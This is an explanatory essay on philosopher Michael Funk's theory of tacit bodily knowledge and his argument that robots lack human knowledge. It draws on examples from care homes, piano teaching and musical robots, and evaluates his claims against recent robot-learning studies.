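# Michael Funk on bodily knowledge and human-robot interaction

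## Michael Funk's work and the ideas behind it

Michael Funk (born 1985) is a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who writes about robots, artificial intelligence and human knowledge. His main idea is that human knowing rests on bodily abilities that people cannot fully put into words and always exercise from some point of view. For example, a person can ride a bicycle, calm a crying child or tell from the feel of a screw that the thread is about to strip. Funk concludes that robots do not have human knowledge, but he expects them to change it, because people will learn new habits from machines that respond to them.

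Funk studied philosophy, German philology and history at TU Dresden and worked there from 2007 to 2015. In February 2016 he moved to Vienna's chair of philosophy of media and technology. He took his doctorate in Vienna and became a senior scientist in the Faculty of Computer Science, according to Aarhus University's *Methodology*, a session programme from a 2024 conference on robots and philosophy. According to the University of Vienna's *Michael Funk*, he also works on the philosophy of music and planned his thesis on social robots and paleoanthropology, the science of early humans. He draws on both interests for examples in his writing on robots.

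Funk states his view most fully in "Humanoid Robots and Human Knowing", a chapter in *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014), which he edited with Bernhard Irrgang. The book grew out of a conference at TU Dresden on 11 and 12 November 2010, and most of its chapters began as lectures there. Funk borrows concepts at nearly every step of his chapter, most of them from Irrgang, who held the Dresden chair in the philosophy of technology. A later chapter, "Paleoanthropology and Social Robotics" (2018), extends the account to prehistory and adds a scheme of three layers.

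Since then Funk has written mostly on ethics. His textbook on robot and AI ethics, *Roboter- und KI-Ethik* (2022), opens a series on the ethics of technology (University of Vienna, *Publications*). The 2025 paper listed in the computer-science bibliography *Michael Funk* is about sharing data from smart electricity meters. Philosophers at the Stuttgart supercomputing centre invited him to lecture in February 2026 on AI and ethics and on technical responsibility (Philosophy@HLRS, *Monthly Archives*, 2026). But he has kept returning to bodily knowledge, and he now relies on it in his ethics.

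### From reading texts to handling things

Funk begins the 2014 chapter with hermeneutics, the theory of understanding and interpretation. It started as the art of interpreting the Bible. In the early nineteenth century the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher broadened it into a general method for interpreting texts, and in the twentieth Hans-Georg Gadamer continued the tradition. Funk calls this tradition "linguistic hermeneutics" because it deals with words. The label is a little unfair to Gadamer, whose *Truth and Method* opens with a long discussion of art and play.

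Funk's complaint about the tradition is partly historical. He thinks that as the natural sciences and engineering broke away from philosophy in the nineteenth century, philosophers became defensive and looked for a method that was neither scientific nor technical. They chose the reading of texts, and lost sight of what scientists and technicians do. Leibniz had still been both a philosopher and a technician. In robotics today, engineers know how to develop, build and repair the machines, while philosophers reflect on their use and ethics. (Funk adds in a footnote that people who use robots at home have a third kind of expertise, and need neither an engineer's nor a philosopher's training.) A hermeneutics confined to texts cannot bridge this gap, because it gives philosophers no access to knowledge like that of an engineer who hears from the noise of a joint that a bearing is wearing out.

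The history is only a sketch. Schleiermacher lectured on hermeneutics from 1805, well before positivism had put anyone on the defensive. Wilhelm Dilthey, who later in the century set the "understanding" of the humanities against the "explanation" of the natural sciences, would fit the story better, but Funk does not discuss him. The complaint does not depend on why hermeneutics narrowed to texts, since engineers still have to interpret things that are not texts. Funk cites the philosopher Hans Poser, who observed that an engineer with a concrete problem has to understand a particular situation as a unique case. People usually credit scholars in the humanities with that skill.

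The wider hermeneutics Funk wants comes out of phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Edmund Husserl founded the movement, and in his late *Crisis* book of the 1930s he moved away from a detached, mathematical observer towards a person who acts bodily in the everyday world. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time*, described how a carpenter understands a hammer by hammering with it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made the perceiving body central to his philosophy. The American philosopher Don Ihde built on all three in his postphenomenology, the study of how technologies shape human perception and action. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls interpretation that extends to things "material hermeneutics", and Irrgang speaks of *Technikhermeneutik*, a hermeneutics of technology. Funk uses "material" to mean both the tool and the hand that holds it.

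For Funk, bodily understanding can count as interpretation because it can be wrong, as a reading of a text can, and the success or failure of an action shows whether it is. Following Irrgang and the philosopher Matthias Jung, he treats understanding as a learning process that the results of one's actions correct. For example, someone who steps onto a stopped escalator lurches because their body is braced for the step to move. They have misinterpreted the escalator without putting anything into words, and their body will do better on the next try.

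### Tacit knowledge, handling-knowledge and the lived body

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell." People show tacit knowledge in what they do, but they cannot fully put it into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowded station but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Propositional knowledge, by contrast, can be stated in sentences that are true or false, such as "the train leaves at 9.14".

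Irrgang's "handling-knowledge" (*Umgangswissen*) is close to Polanyi's idea but specifically concerns the use of technical things. The tenant of an old flat knows to pull the front door inwards and lift the handle a little before turning the key. A guest with the same key and a written note will fumble for a minute or two. According to the designer and philosopher Manja Unger-Büttner, writing elsewhere in the 2014 volume, Irrgang places the essence of technology in this ability to handle artefacts and regards it as closer to an art than a science. He similarly takes the mind to be a matter of competence more than consciousness.

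German has two words for the body, and Funk keeps one of them in his English text because English blurs the difference. *Körper* is the body as an object, which a doctor can weigh and X-ray. *Leib* is the lived body, the body as a person feels it. Someone who wakes at night and reaches for the light switch does not treat their arm as an object whose position they have to work out. Tacit knowledge and handling-knowledge belong to the lived body, which is why Funk thinks a physical description of the arm leaves something out.

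Ten years later, he applied these ideas to moral and political questions. His conference paper on Polanyi, published as Funk (2025), *What is the Role of Personal Knowledge in Social Robotics*, grew out of the Aarhus talk. In the abstract of that talk, he treats "personal" and "tacit" knowledge as synonyms, compares them to practical wisdom in ethics, and counts shared traditions of tacit knowing among the critical infrastructure of liberal democracies. In a German chapter, Funk (2024), *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus* ("Between the AI Act and posthumanism"), he gives a good example of the difference such knowledge makes, using the fallacy of inferring how things ought to be from how they are. A person can know the definition by heart, spot the fallacy in somebody's argument, or notice and avoid it in daily life. A student may do the first two in an exam and later tell a new colleague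 that the office should work a certain way because it always has.

### Five forms of knowledge and six perspectives

In 2014 Funk sorted human knowledge into five forms. He gives the list with almost no definitions, but his usage suggests these:

1. Bodily movement: knowing how to move and how to adjust the movement to what one senses, as in catching a ball.
2. Perception: knowing by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting or smelling, as when a cook hears that the oil is hot enough.
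3. Emotion: knowing through feeling, as when someone senses that a joke has hurt a friend.
4. Propositions: knowing what one can state in true or false sentences.
5. Philosophical reflection: thinking about one's own knowing and acting. Funk, following Irrgang, considers this typical of human beings and ties it both to practical success and to logical truth.

He does not think that these occur separately. He writes that philosophers cut them apart with a "scalpel" and should then look at the cut surface too. Emotion is the weakest entry. A person who panics at a harmless spider has a mistaken feeling about it, so some feelings must not be knowledge, and Funk does not say which. The test of success and failure might be extended to feelings, so that a feeling counts as knowledge if it guides people well, but he does not extend it.

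The other half of the scheme is perspectivity, the fact that a person always knows and acts from some point of view. Funk distinguishes six perspectives, three singular and three plural.

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1PP: "I", the person who acts | 1PPP: one's own culture, with its language, gestures, norms and values |
| Second person | 2PP: "you", the other who responds | 2PPP: foreign cultures |
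| Third person | 3PP: an outside observer | 3PPP: what should hold across all cultures, such as natural laws and ethical arguments |

Philosophers discussed the role of the second person long before Funk. Descartes looked for certainty in "I think, therefore I am", and in Funk's reading he moved from the "I" to objective knowledge without needing anybody else. Ludwig Feuerbach objected in the 1840s that human beings are social and bodily from the start. Later, Paul Ricoeur argued that selfhood and otherness cannot be separated. Funk sides with Feuerbach and Ricoeur, and holds that people learn what their own actions mean from how others respond.

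The plural perspectives are less tidy than they look in the table. Irrgang uses the 2PPP for institutions. Funk, in the first footnote of his chapter, gives the 2PPP to foreign cultures and assigns institutions to the 3PPP. This puts political and legal organisations in the same category as the laws of nature, along with technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. The change suits a book about Germany and Japan, which needs a place for the foreign culture. It suits institutions less well, because the laws of nature are the same everywhere, while a German regulation on nursing homes applies only in Germany. The assignment makes most sense for bodies with worldwide aims, such as the United Nations. Funk himself wavers, since in his conclusion he wants institutional frameworks "within the 1PPP and 3PPP".

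Funk hypothesizes that people intertwine all five forms of knowledge while they match their actions to the responses of others within a culture. In an invented example that is not from Funk, a humanoid robot in a German care home hands an elderly woman a cup of tea. Her fingers close around the cup and tighten as the robot lets go (movement). She feels the heat and the weight (perception) and is slightly uneasy, or perhaps relieved that the grip held (emotion). She knows that the tea is peppermint (proposition). Afterwards she wonders whether it made sense to say thank you (reflection).

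The same example of the cup illustrates the different perspectives. The woman reaches for it as an "I". The robot is something like a "you" to her, because it faces her, speaks and waits for her hand. Ihde calls such a machine a "quasi-other", and for Funk it acts as a kind of mirror in which people come to understand themselves. A technician who reads the grip force off a screen is the outside observer. The woman has learned from her own culture to take the cup by the handle and say thanks. A Japanese visitor might expect the robot to offer the cup with both hands, which to the woman is a custom from a foreign culture. Some things are the same for everyone, such as the rate at which the tea cools.

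The scheme works here as a way of sorting. With it, one can see, for instance, that the technician's figures and the woman's unease are both about the handover but come from different standpoints. Its status as a scientific hypothesis is more doubtful, because Funk names no observation that would count against it, and one could describe almost any human activity in these terms.

### The apriority of situations

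Funk argues that the technician by the screen is still part of the situation, even though she seems to observe it from outside. He draws on the "apriority of situations" (*Situationsapriori*), a concept from the Dresden philosopher Thomas Rentsch. "A priori" here means in place before a person does or thinks anything. People always find themselves already in a situation, with a particular body, among particular people and with something at stake, and they act from there. Funk applies this to engineering and philosophy as much as to music, and he quotes Ihde's similar claim that "our action, experience and knowledge is situated."

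People therefore still take the third-person perspective, but they do so from within the first-person perspective. The technician decided what to record, and she reads the numbers to help with a repair that somebody is waiting for. Funk writes that people ascribe actions from the 3PP "embedded into the 1PP".

The apriority of situations can be read modestly, as the claim that every observer is in some particular situation and that it is worth asking which, or ambitiously, as the claim that no finding holds beyond the situation in which it was made. Funk must mean the modest claim, because his own 3PPP contains natural laws and he says that physical theory is the same all over the world while ways of handling tools differ. The apriority of situations therefore gives him a reason to deny that the technician's figures are all there is to know about the handover, but no reason to distrust them.

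He is less clear about what a situation is. In an abstract published by Aarhus University for the 2024 session where Funk spoke on Polanyi, the philosopher Tom Poljanšek complained that people who call their approaches "situated" usually don't explain what a situation is. Funk's chapter is open to that complaint, because he offers no way to decide whether the woman's situation is the three seconds of the handover, her afternoon, or her whole life in the home.

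## The argument that robots do not have human knowledge

However widely one draws the woman's situation, Funk does not think that the robot with the teacup shares it with her. In his chapter in Funk and Irrgang, he defines a humanoid robot simply as a robot that looks human, and asks whether such a machine has human knowledge as well. He thinks not. He spreads his reasons over the chapter, but they fit together like this:

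1. Human knowing combines five forms of knowledge, and people exercise them from several perspectives, in situations that they cannot fully foresee.
2. Much of this knowing is tacit, and people cannot turn all of it into propositions.
3. Engineers can build into a robot only what an outside observer can state.
4. A robot that looks human therefore does not have human knowledge.

If the conclusion is only about looks, it needs little argument, since a shop-window dummy looks human and knows nothing. But Funk also writes that robots "cannot replace human knowing", or human creativity, and he means robots in general. This stronger claim depends on the third step, for which he offers very little support. He observes that roboticists approach people through mathematics and physics, so that human movement and perception become "copper, silicon and iron" and human thought becomes "0 and 1". He then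 infers, without further argument, that robots cannot have the knowledge that people cannot state. He adds that the living body's ways of knowing are much more complex. That may be true, but complexity is a matter of degree, and engineers can build more complex machines.

### Unforeseeable incidents and missing perspectives

Funk finds support in the German philosopher Peter Janich, who asked whether anyone could design a robot to take over creative human action "in an equivalent, like-for-like way". Janich thought this impossible because the designer would have to foresee the unforeseeable. Suppose that a resident of the care home faints with her cardigan stuck in a drawer. A nurse who has never seen this happen will still do something sensible, but the people who programmed the home's robot probably did not foresee it.

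The argument holds against a designer who writes down a response to each incident in advance. But designers can also give a machine a method for finding a response once an incident occurs. The programmers of strong chess computers did not foresee the positions in which their machines beat them. This shows that a designer can prepare a machine for a case without foreseeing it. It does not prove that a robot could cope with the cardigan, because care homes do not have fixed rules as chess does.

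Janich has a better argument about communication. A translator has to capture what one person wants of another, and if there is doubt, only those two people can settle it. For example, a patient tells a nurse through a translation device that the pain is "not too bad". He may want her to leave him alone, or he may be too polite to ask for a stronger painkiller. Even if the device translated every word correctly, only the patient and the nurse can settle what he meant. Funk relies on this argument again in his chapter on early humans and social robots, published in *Postphenomenological Methodologies* (2018), edited by Aagaard, Friis and colleagues. He concludes that technical systems cannot replace human competence in communicating. The argument supports only the narrower claim that people have the last word on what they mean, and a machine might still understand them rather well.

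In *Intersubjectivity, “Other Intelligences” and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction*, a 2008 article that Funk quotes, Irrgang denies that robots have any point of view. He writes that animals have only a first-person perspective and that "robots have no perspectivity." A robot behaves within a frame that its programmers set, and an animal within patterns that nature sets. Human beings act within a horizon that they partly shape. Irrgang adds that a robot cannot give itself instructions and has no consciousness.

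In the same article, however, Irrgang holds that people can only attribute mental states to others, whether humans, animals or machines, and can never describe them. If so, saying that robots have no perspective means declining to attribute one to them, and Irrgang needs to give reasons for this. His reasons mostly concern how programmers fix a robot's behaviour in advance, and they were stronger when programmers wrote every instruction. He also grants that people have "implanted a part of our instrumental tacit knowledge into machines". This is awkward for Funk, whose argument works only if machines lack tacit knowledge for as long as people cannot state it.

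### What it means for a robot to act

Funk still allows that a robot can "act", though he keeps the word in quotation marks. Following Janich, he treats action as something people ascribe to an event when they interpret it. For example, when a robot vacuum cleaner turns round at the top of the stairs, its owner may say that it avoided them. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, accepts such talk as long as the speaker describes the robot from outside and leaves aside whether it is a person, and Funk accepts it on the same terms.

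Irrgang calls what a robot does "action without acting subject", an idea he takes from Ricoeur. An action has a goal and a sequence of steps, which an observer can record and an engineer can build into a machine. Human action also involves what Irrgang calls execution (*Vollzug*), meaning that somebody who can say "I" carries it out. A dizzy man who stops at the top of the stairs has the same goal and steps as a robot vacuum cleaner that stops there, but he is also afraid of falling. Irrgang therefore holds that a robot's action can be judged good or bad, but that the programmer is responsible for it.

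Observers ascribe actions to both the man and the vacuum cleaner, so ascription alone cannot distinguish them. The difference lies entirely in the execution, which no observer can see. Funk adopts Irrgang's view that robots lack this execution and adds no argument of his own.

### Six forms of tool

By 2018 Funk wanted to say more exactly how much of an action people can hand over to a tool. He distinguishes six forms of technical tool by who supplies the energy, who carries out the movement and who controls the action, which includes setting its aim and monitoring it. Machines and automats share a row in the table below because Funk describes them together.

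| Form | Energy | Movement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handcraft (hand axe) | The user's body | The user | The user |
| 2. Machine and 3. Automat (weaving machine, excavator) | The tool | The tool performs some of the routine; people solve problems | People |
| 4. Embedded technical autonomy (social robot) | The tool | The tool, which also solves some problems | People |
| 5. Technical semi-autonomy (social robot) | The tool | The tool, which also solves some problems | The tool sets some aims; people supervise and step in |
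| 6. Autonomy (hypothetical) | The tool | The tool | The tool |

Social robots fall under forms 4 and 5 because they do more than repeat a routine, while people still decide what they are for. A robot of form 4 can reply spontaneously to a sentence nobody planned for, which is already hard to reconcile with Janich's argument about unforeseeable incidents. For form 5, Funk imagines a robot whose owner keeps forgetting the house key. The robot uses its record of the owner's habits to choose a new aim and starts a game to train the owner's memory. People still monitor it and intervene if something goes wrong.

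Funk called form 6 science fiction, though "not totally inconceivable", and did not expect it in the foreseeable future. He made that forecast in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is no guide to what machines can do now. It is also unclear what would refute the forecast. Funk describes form 6 as total autonomy, but also says that such a tool would have all the senses and cognitive abilities of a human body. He does not say whether a machine that chose its own aims and ran without supervision, but had no sense of taste, would qualify.

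### Robots that learn what nobody has stated

Roboticists have since found a way to avoid the third step of the 2014 argument. A robot can learn a skill from demonstrations or by trial and error, without anyone having to state the skill first. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes robot arms trained on tasks such as pushing a memory module into a circuit board, fitting a timing belt and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. People first demonstrated each task by steering the arm. The arm then practised using camera images, and a person briefly took over when it went wrong. The only feedback the arm received was whether an attempt had succeeded. After one to two and a half hours of practice, the arms succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as arms trained with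 the comparison methods and worked 1.8 times as fast.

These arms practised the same few tasks at a bench. Researchers at the American company Physical Intelligence tried less predictable surroundings in *π0.5* (2025). They trained a model on data that included about 400 hours of robots doing housework in about 100 homes, then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to the model. The robots managed a range of tasks but still made mistakes. They repeatedly had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, which the tenant of an old flat learns to use within a week.

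Robots now learn in ways that Funk himself associates with tacit knowledge. In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* ("Not-knowing is power!"), a chapter from 2024, he follows Polanyi in saying that a master passes on a skill to an apprentice by example and cannot teach it through rules. In *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus*, he lists imitation and trial and error among the ways people acquire tacit knowledge. The robot arms learned by imitation and by trial and error too.

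A robot arm's learned skill is stored as a very large set of numbers in a neural network. If those numbers count as a statement of the skill, then people can formally describe this piece of tacit knowledge after all. If they do not count, because nobody can read them as instructions, then a robot can have a skill that nobody has stated. Either way, people's inability to put a skill into words is no reason to think that a robot cannot have it.

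In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!*, Funk discusses what he calls the "good old argument" that computers calculate better than people but cannot replace bodily skills. He associates it with the critics Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1970s, and admits that it seems long obsolete now that there is machine learning and robots work beside people. But he insists that humans and machines still differ in kind. He holds that intuition, imagination and a craftsman's manual skill are not digital, because they do not consist of separate, countable states. He regards machine "learning" as a metaphor for a technical procedure.

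Polanyi's support for this argument is doubtful. Funk quotes him as saying that connoisseurship survives in science and technology only where nobody has yet managed to replace it with measurement, which suggests that the boundary between the two moves. Funk also quotes Polanyi's view that the long practical training of chemists and doctors shows how much of their art nobody can spell out. But a robot may still be able to practise a skill that nobody can spell out.

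Funk's best reply would be that performing a skill is different from living it. He writes in *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus* that machines can at most simulate some of people's personal knowledge and cannot authentically live it. It makes no difference to the robot arm whether the engine with the new timing belt ever runs. The nurse who frees the cardigan has been frightened before herself, and she will have to ring the resident's daughter that evening. People may reasonably care about this difference when they choose who looks after their mother.

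This reply, however, makes the claim true by definition. If human knowledge means the knowledge that a living person has in living, no experiment could show that robots have it. The claim then has no bearing on which tasks a robot can do or how well it does them, so it doesn't help a care home decide whether a robot could take over some of the nurse's work. It is also hard to reconcile with Funk's own test of success and failure, by which the robot arm knows how to fit a timing belt. He could reply that the test applies only where there is an acting subject. But then the robot would fail the test because it is not an acting subject, even if it always succeeded at the task.

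To make lived participation more than a definition, Funk would have to name something that people can do because they live their knowledge and that robots fail at because they don't. Janich's conversations, in which two people settle what one of them meant, are probably the most promising place to look.

### The dispute over robots as tools

Funk calls robots tools in both chapters. Irrgang is blunter, calling them "mere tools and not acting subjects" and seeing no fundamental difference between an automatic loom and a humanoid robot. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose chapter in Funk and Irrgang immediately precedes Funk's, attacks an assumption behind such statements. Scientists and engineers commonly separate what a robot really is, a machine that runs code, from how it appears to people. Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can know a robot's "correct" status. A robot can appear as a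 machine and also as a quasi-other, and which of these people see depends on their bodies and their culture. On this view, "machine" is already one way of seeing the robot, so people do not first perceive a neutral machine and then add an interpretation.

The criticism applies more strongly to Irrgang than to Funk. Funk does not belittle social robots by comparing them with hand axes, since he thinks hand axes helped to make human beings what they are. He also says that he is not looking for the one true essence of a technology, and offers his scheme as a practical aid to interpretation. If he offers "tool" only as a useful way of looking at robots, Coeckelbergh has little to object to. But Funk cannot also claim that robots are tools independently of any point of view, because he thinks that everyone sees them from some point of view.

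Funk gives two reasons for preferring the word "tool". The first comes from a German study of robotics by Thomas Christaller and colleagues, who wrote in 2001 that the state of the technology hardly allowed any other interpretation. This reason weakens as the technology changes, and Funk suggests that "tool" might be the wrong word for a machine of form 6. The second reason, which has held up better, is Irrgang's view that people who think of a robot as a tool can reflect more clearly on its purposes.

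Coeckelbergh reaches similar questions in a different way. He wants designers and policy makers to imagine how a particular robot would fit into people's way of life and how it might change what they find valuable. Suppose a company sells a lonely man a companion robot and tells him that it misses him when he goes out. Most people would say the company has deceived him, but this is harder to say if no view of the robot is more correct than any other.

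Questions of this kind dominate Funk's recent writing on AI, which he prefers to call "technical information processing". His older themes also appear in the title of his book *Künstliche Intelligenz, Verkörperung und Autonomie* ("Artificial intelligence, embodiment and autonomy"). In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* he compares chatbots to radios because in both cases, he says, people are ultimately speaking to people. The comparison is strained, since a chatbot, unlike a radio, can produce a sentence that nobody has said before. He uses it to remind readers that people make these systems and that the systems carry their makers' interests and prejudices.

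Funk now worries less that machines will acquire human knowledge than that people will reduce their idea of knowledge to what computers do best. As part of the remedy, he recommends dialogue between people who are physically present in *Zwischen KI-Monopol, schwarzem Feminismus und rettender Kritik* (2025), an article on digital ethics and media education, because he thinks AI and social media monopolies encourage a monoculture of knowledge.

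Funk has since turned the tool view into an argument about responsibility. In *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus*, he criticises the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who describes matter as active and extends responsibility beyond human beings. Funk fears that if machines count as agents on a level with people, nobody will answer for the harm the machines do. He links the role of human oversight in the EU's AI Act to the philosopher Hans Lenk's remark that a decision-making computer system does not become a morally responsible person, even if it can learn.

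Funk could grant robots a good deal of skill, and perhaps some knowledge, and still hold their makers responsible. Similarly, a dog knows its way home and can tell when its owner is in a bad mood, but under German law the owner is still generally liable if the dog bites someone.

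## What music and musical robots show

Funk takes his most detailed examples of bodily knowledge from the piano. Music suits his purpose because a pianist needs both knowledge that people can write down and knowledge that they cannot, often for the same bar. Music is also a good test for robots because machines have played the right notes for centuries, which leaves the question of what else a musician does.

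### The Moonlight Sonata and the piano lesson

Funk (2011), in *Vom Blick zum Klang* ("From sight to sound"), works through the opening of Beethoven's Moonlight Sonata. Each line of the score begins with four sharps, which can stand for E major or C-sharp minor, so a reader has to look at the notes to tell which. The left hand starts on a low octave of C sharps, and the right hand plays G sharp, C sharp and E above it, which together make a C-sharp minor chord. Knowing that the movement is in C-sharp minor is propositional knowledge, which someone who has never touched a piano could work out from the page.

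To play the movement, a pianist also has to know how heavy the keys are and which touch produces which sound. Funk counts this as interpretation too, carried out with the hands. In one bar of Debussy's *Rêverie*, for example, the chords have both dots, which normally mean "play these short", and a slur, which normally means "join these up". Funk suggests playing the chords short with the hands while holding the pedal down with the foot. The marking is less contradictory than he makes it sound, because musicians have a name for the combination (portato). But a pianist who knows the name still has to work out how long to hold each chord on a particular piano.

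He divides this bodily knowledge further using Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game" and how a clarinet sounds. One can state the height in metres. Funk treats the use of a word as a kind of handling-knowledge, and the sound of a clarinet as perceptual knowledge, which people get only by hearing one. Similarly, a friend who had never heard Arthur Rubinstein play Chopin wouldn't know how it sounds, however much Funk praised it.

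Funk concludes that a great pianist's bodily knowledge dies with the pianist, except for what students have picked up. His chapter in Funk and Irrgang describes how they learn it. A student and a teacher sit side by side at the piano. The student copies the teacher's hands, gets the phrase wrong and tries again, and neither has to speak. The student is the "I" (1PP), and the teacher, who responds with a gesture, is the "you" (2PP). Both rely on their own culture's tradition of piano playing (1PPP).

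Funk does not cover the other three perspectives here, but they are easy to add. A digital piano could record how fast each key went down, which is an outside observer's view (3PP). A sitar player trained in Indian raga would bring a foreign tradition (2PPP). The physics of a vibrating string is the same for both instruments (3PPP).

Real piano teachers talk a good deal. Instructions like "let the wrist drop" help only a student who tries them at the keys and feels the difference, so the talk supplements the copying rather than replacing it.

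Funk and Coeckelbergh (2013) ask in the title of their chapter, *Is gesture knowledge?*, whether the movement of the teacher's hand itself counts as knowledge, and Funk's own writing implies that it does. In "Mozart to Robot", another chapter in Funk and Irrgang, he and the musicologist Jörg Jewanski describe a musical gesture as a meaningful combination of sound and movement. They follow the music researcher Rolf Inge Godøy, who thinks people perceive music partly by imagining the actions that would produce it. On this view, a pianist who hears a phrase already has some idea of how to play it. The gesture also meets Funk's test of success and failure, because the student can hear when it has gone wrong.

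### Technique, performance and forms of life

A student also has to learn what counts as playing well, which depends on more people than the two at the piano. Coeckelbergh and Funk (2018), in *Wittgenstein as a Philosopher of Technology*, explain this with Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning depends on how people use it in shared activities, which he called "language-games". These activities belong to a wider way of living, a "form of life". He also compared words to the tools in a toolbox. Coeckelbergh and Funk reverse the comparison and argue that tools, like words, make sense only within shared activities. In a culture without writing, for example, nobody would understand a word processor, even if it worked perfectly.

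They therefore describe the use of technology as performance, because its success depends partly on what other people make of it, and as technique, because it takes practice. Music involves both. Training changes what musicians can hear as well as what their fingers can do, and musicians judge an interpretation of a score by whether the performance succeeds.

Coeckelbergh and Funk call forms of life "transcendental", Kant's term for the conditions that make something possible, because they make performances possible. They add that performances can also change a form of life, and give the electric guitar as an example. At first, they say, the habits of classical musicians shaped how many people played it. Younger guitarists then developed their own styles, which, along with new ways of dressing and talking, became the starting point for the next players. The example fits the theory well, but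 it is brief and leaves out the blues and jazz players who took up the instrument early.

They are more cautious about robots than Funk was in 2014. They doubt that talking robots can fully take part in language-games, because engineers give them correct sentences without the unspoken knowledge that people get by growing up in a form of life. But they accept that robots might become part of a form of life as people use them, and they say that this is not "an either/or question". They support their argument by saying that translation is so difficult for computers because algorithms work with explicit knowledge. That remark is now outdated, because language models translate well and learned to do so mostly from examples.

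### Mozart, Nancarrow and Beethoven

Funk and Jewanski use three cases from the history of music to work out what robots might do for musicians. In October 1790 Mozart wrote to his wife that he was composing an adagio for a watchmaker and hoped to give her a few ducats. He called it "a kind of composition which I detest" and kept stopping out of boredom. The piece was for a small clockwork organ in which a turning barrel sounded the pipes, and Mozart found the pipes shrill and childish. He eventually got a bigger instrument, and the music is very good. Beethoven copied out another of Mozart's pieces for mechanical organ for himself.

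Conlon Nancarrow (1912–1997) chose to compose for a machine, the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of punched paper. He wrote about fifty studies for it. A human pianist can play about 15 notes a second, and a player piano up to 100. In one study, one voice speeds up while the other slows down. Another study is a canon in twelve voices. Nancarrow liked complicated rhythms and was dissatisfied with the performers he had worked with. After he moved to Mexico City in 1940, he also had less contact with virtuoso pianists.

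In the first movement of his Sonata Op. 31 No. 2, Beethoven wrote a passage with the top line in octaves. When the passage returned at a different pitch, his piano's keyboard was too short for the octaves, so he built up the intensity through the harmony instead. Funk and Jewanski, following an earlier study of the sonatas, think the second version is even more intense.

They infer that instruments shape what people create, but that the creativity is still people's own. Beethoven's piano limited him, they write, but "did not tell him what he should do". They expect the same of musical robots, which they see as tools that may inspire new styles without replacing musicians, composers or teachers.

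The inference is sound for these three instruments, because none of them chooses notes. A musical robot might, so we can't tell from their history whether it would be creative. Nancarrow's studies are also a problem for Funk's emphasis on gesture, because nobody plays them by hand. Funk and Jewanski reply that Nancarrow had first learned to compose for human players and brought that experience to composing for the machine. This shows that the composer needed bodily knowledge of music, but not that the performer needs any.

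### Robots that play along

Funk and Irrgang's 2014 volume also includes a small study by Jorge Solis and Atsuo Takanishi, roboticists who worked together at Waseda University in Tokyo. They describe a flute-playing robot with artificial lungs, lips, tongue and fingers that can respond to a musician at two levels. At the beginners' level, the musician moves a virtual slider to change the speed of a fixed tune, and the slider's effect fades when the robot is running out of breath. At the advanced level, the musician first teaches the robot to link the tilt of the musician's own flute to particular notes or melodies. In the trial, a player linked three angles to the notes A, B and C, and could then change the robot's notes by tilting the flute.

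Two beginners, two intermediate players and two professionals tried the system and rated it from 1 to 10 on three points:

- **Responsiveness:** the less experienced players gave higher ratings than the experienced ones.
- **Fit with their own skill:** the less experienced players preferred the beginners' level, and the more experienced players preferred the advanced one.
- **Usefulness for musical expression and inspiration:** players at every level gave middling ratings.

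Six players are enough to find faults in a design. If both professionals find the robot slow to respond, the engineers have a problem to fix. But with only two people in each group, one unusually critical professional could account for much of the difference between groups. The study also didn't compare the robot with a human partner. The ratings don't support Solis and Takanishi's suggestion that musicians may come to prefer robots to people when they look for new forms of expression, and the middling marks for inspiration count slightly against it.

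A newer Waseda robot plays the saxophone and can follow or lead a person's tempo. Cheung and Lin (2026) describe an experiment with it in *Humanoid Musical Robots as Experimental Interfaces for Music-Evoked Emotion*. People tapped their feet to a six-note melody while a camera tracked them. In one condition the robot matched its tempo to theirs. In another it changed its tempo to draw them towards 60 or 120 beats a minute, and this influenced their tapping as intended. A metronome can set someone's pace but cannot follow it. The experiment measured timing, not emotion, and Cheung and Lin do not claim that robots can match the richness of a human performance.

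Shimon is a robot that plays the marimba in jazz groups. According to the survey *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (2026), it listens to a musician's phrase and responds with harmonies or melodies. It bobs its head to give the beat, turns towards the marimba when it is about to lead the next phrase, and turns back to signal that the human should take over. Its designers fixed these signals in advance, but nobody wrote out the notes for each performance. Unlike Beethoven's piano, Shimon offers the musician phrases to answer, which makes it harder to say that all the creativity belongs to the human.

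### Can listeners hear the difference?

Funk makes his strongest claim about musical robots in his own 2014 chapter. He says a robot could sit at a piano and "simulate a piece of music" but could not "creatively interpret the scores with personal articulation". His reason is that the robot cannot relate its actions as an "I" to the responses of a "you" within a musical culture. The claim is partly about how the music sounds and partly about what kind of player produced it, and listeners can judge only the first part.

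Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, asked 125 people to rank four recordings of *Für Elise*, two by human pianists, one by their robot hand and one by a cruder version of it. The 24 trained pianists clearly preferred the humans. Among the 64 people with some piano education and the 37 untrained listeners, the researchers found no significant preference for the humans over the better robot. Every group still ranked the humans higher on average, and the lack of a significant preference does not prove that the performances were equally good.

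Liang and colleagues trained the robot by rewarding it for pressing the right keys, holding its fingers like the pianists in online videos and matching the loudness of a reference performance, which for the listening test came from a human pianist. The robot needed separate training for each piece and aimed at only four levels of loudness. Funk could fairly call this simulation, since a person had already decided how the piece should go. But he also thought that only pupils could pass on a pianist's bodily knowledge, and this robot picked up some of it from videos.

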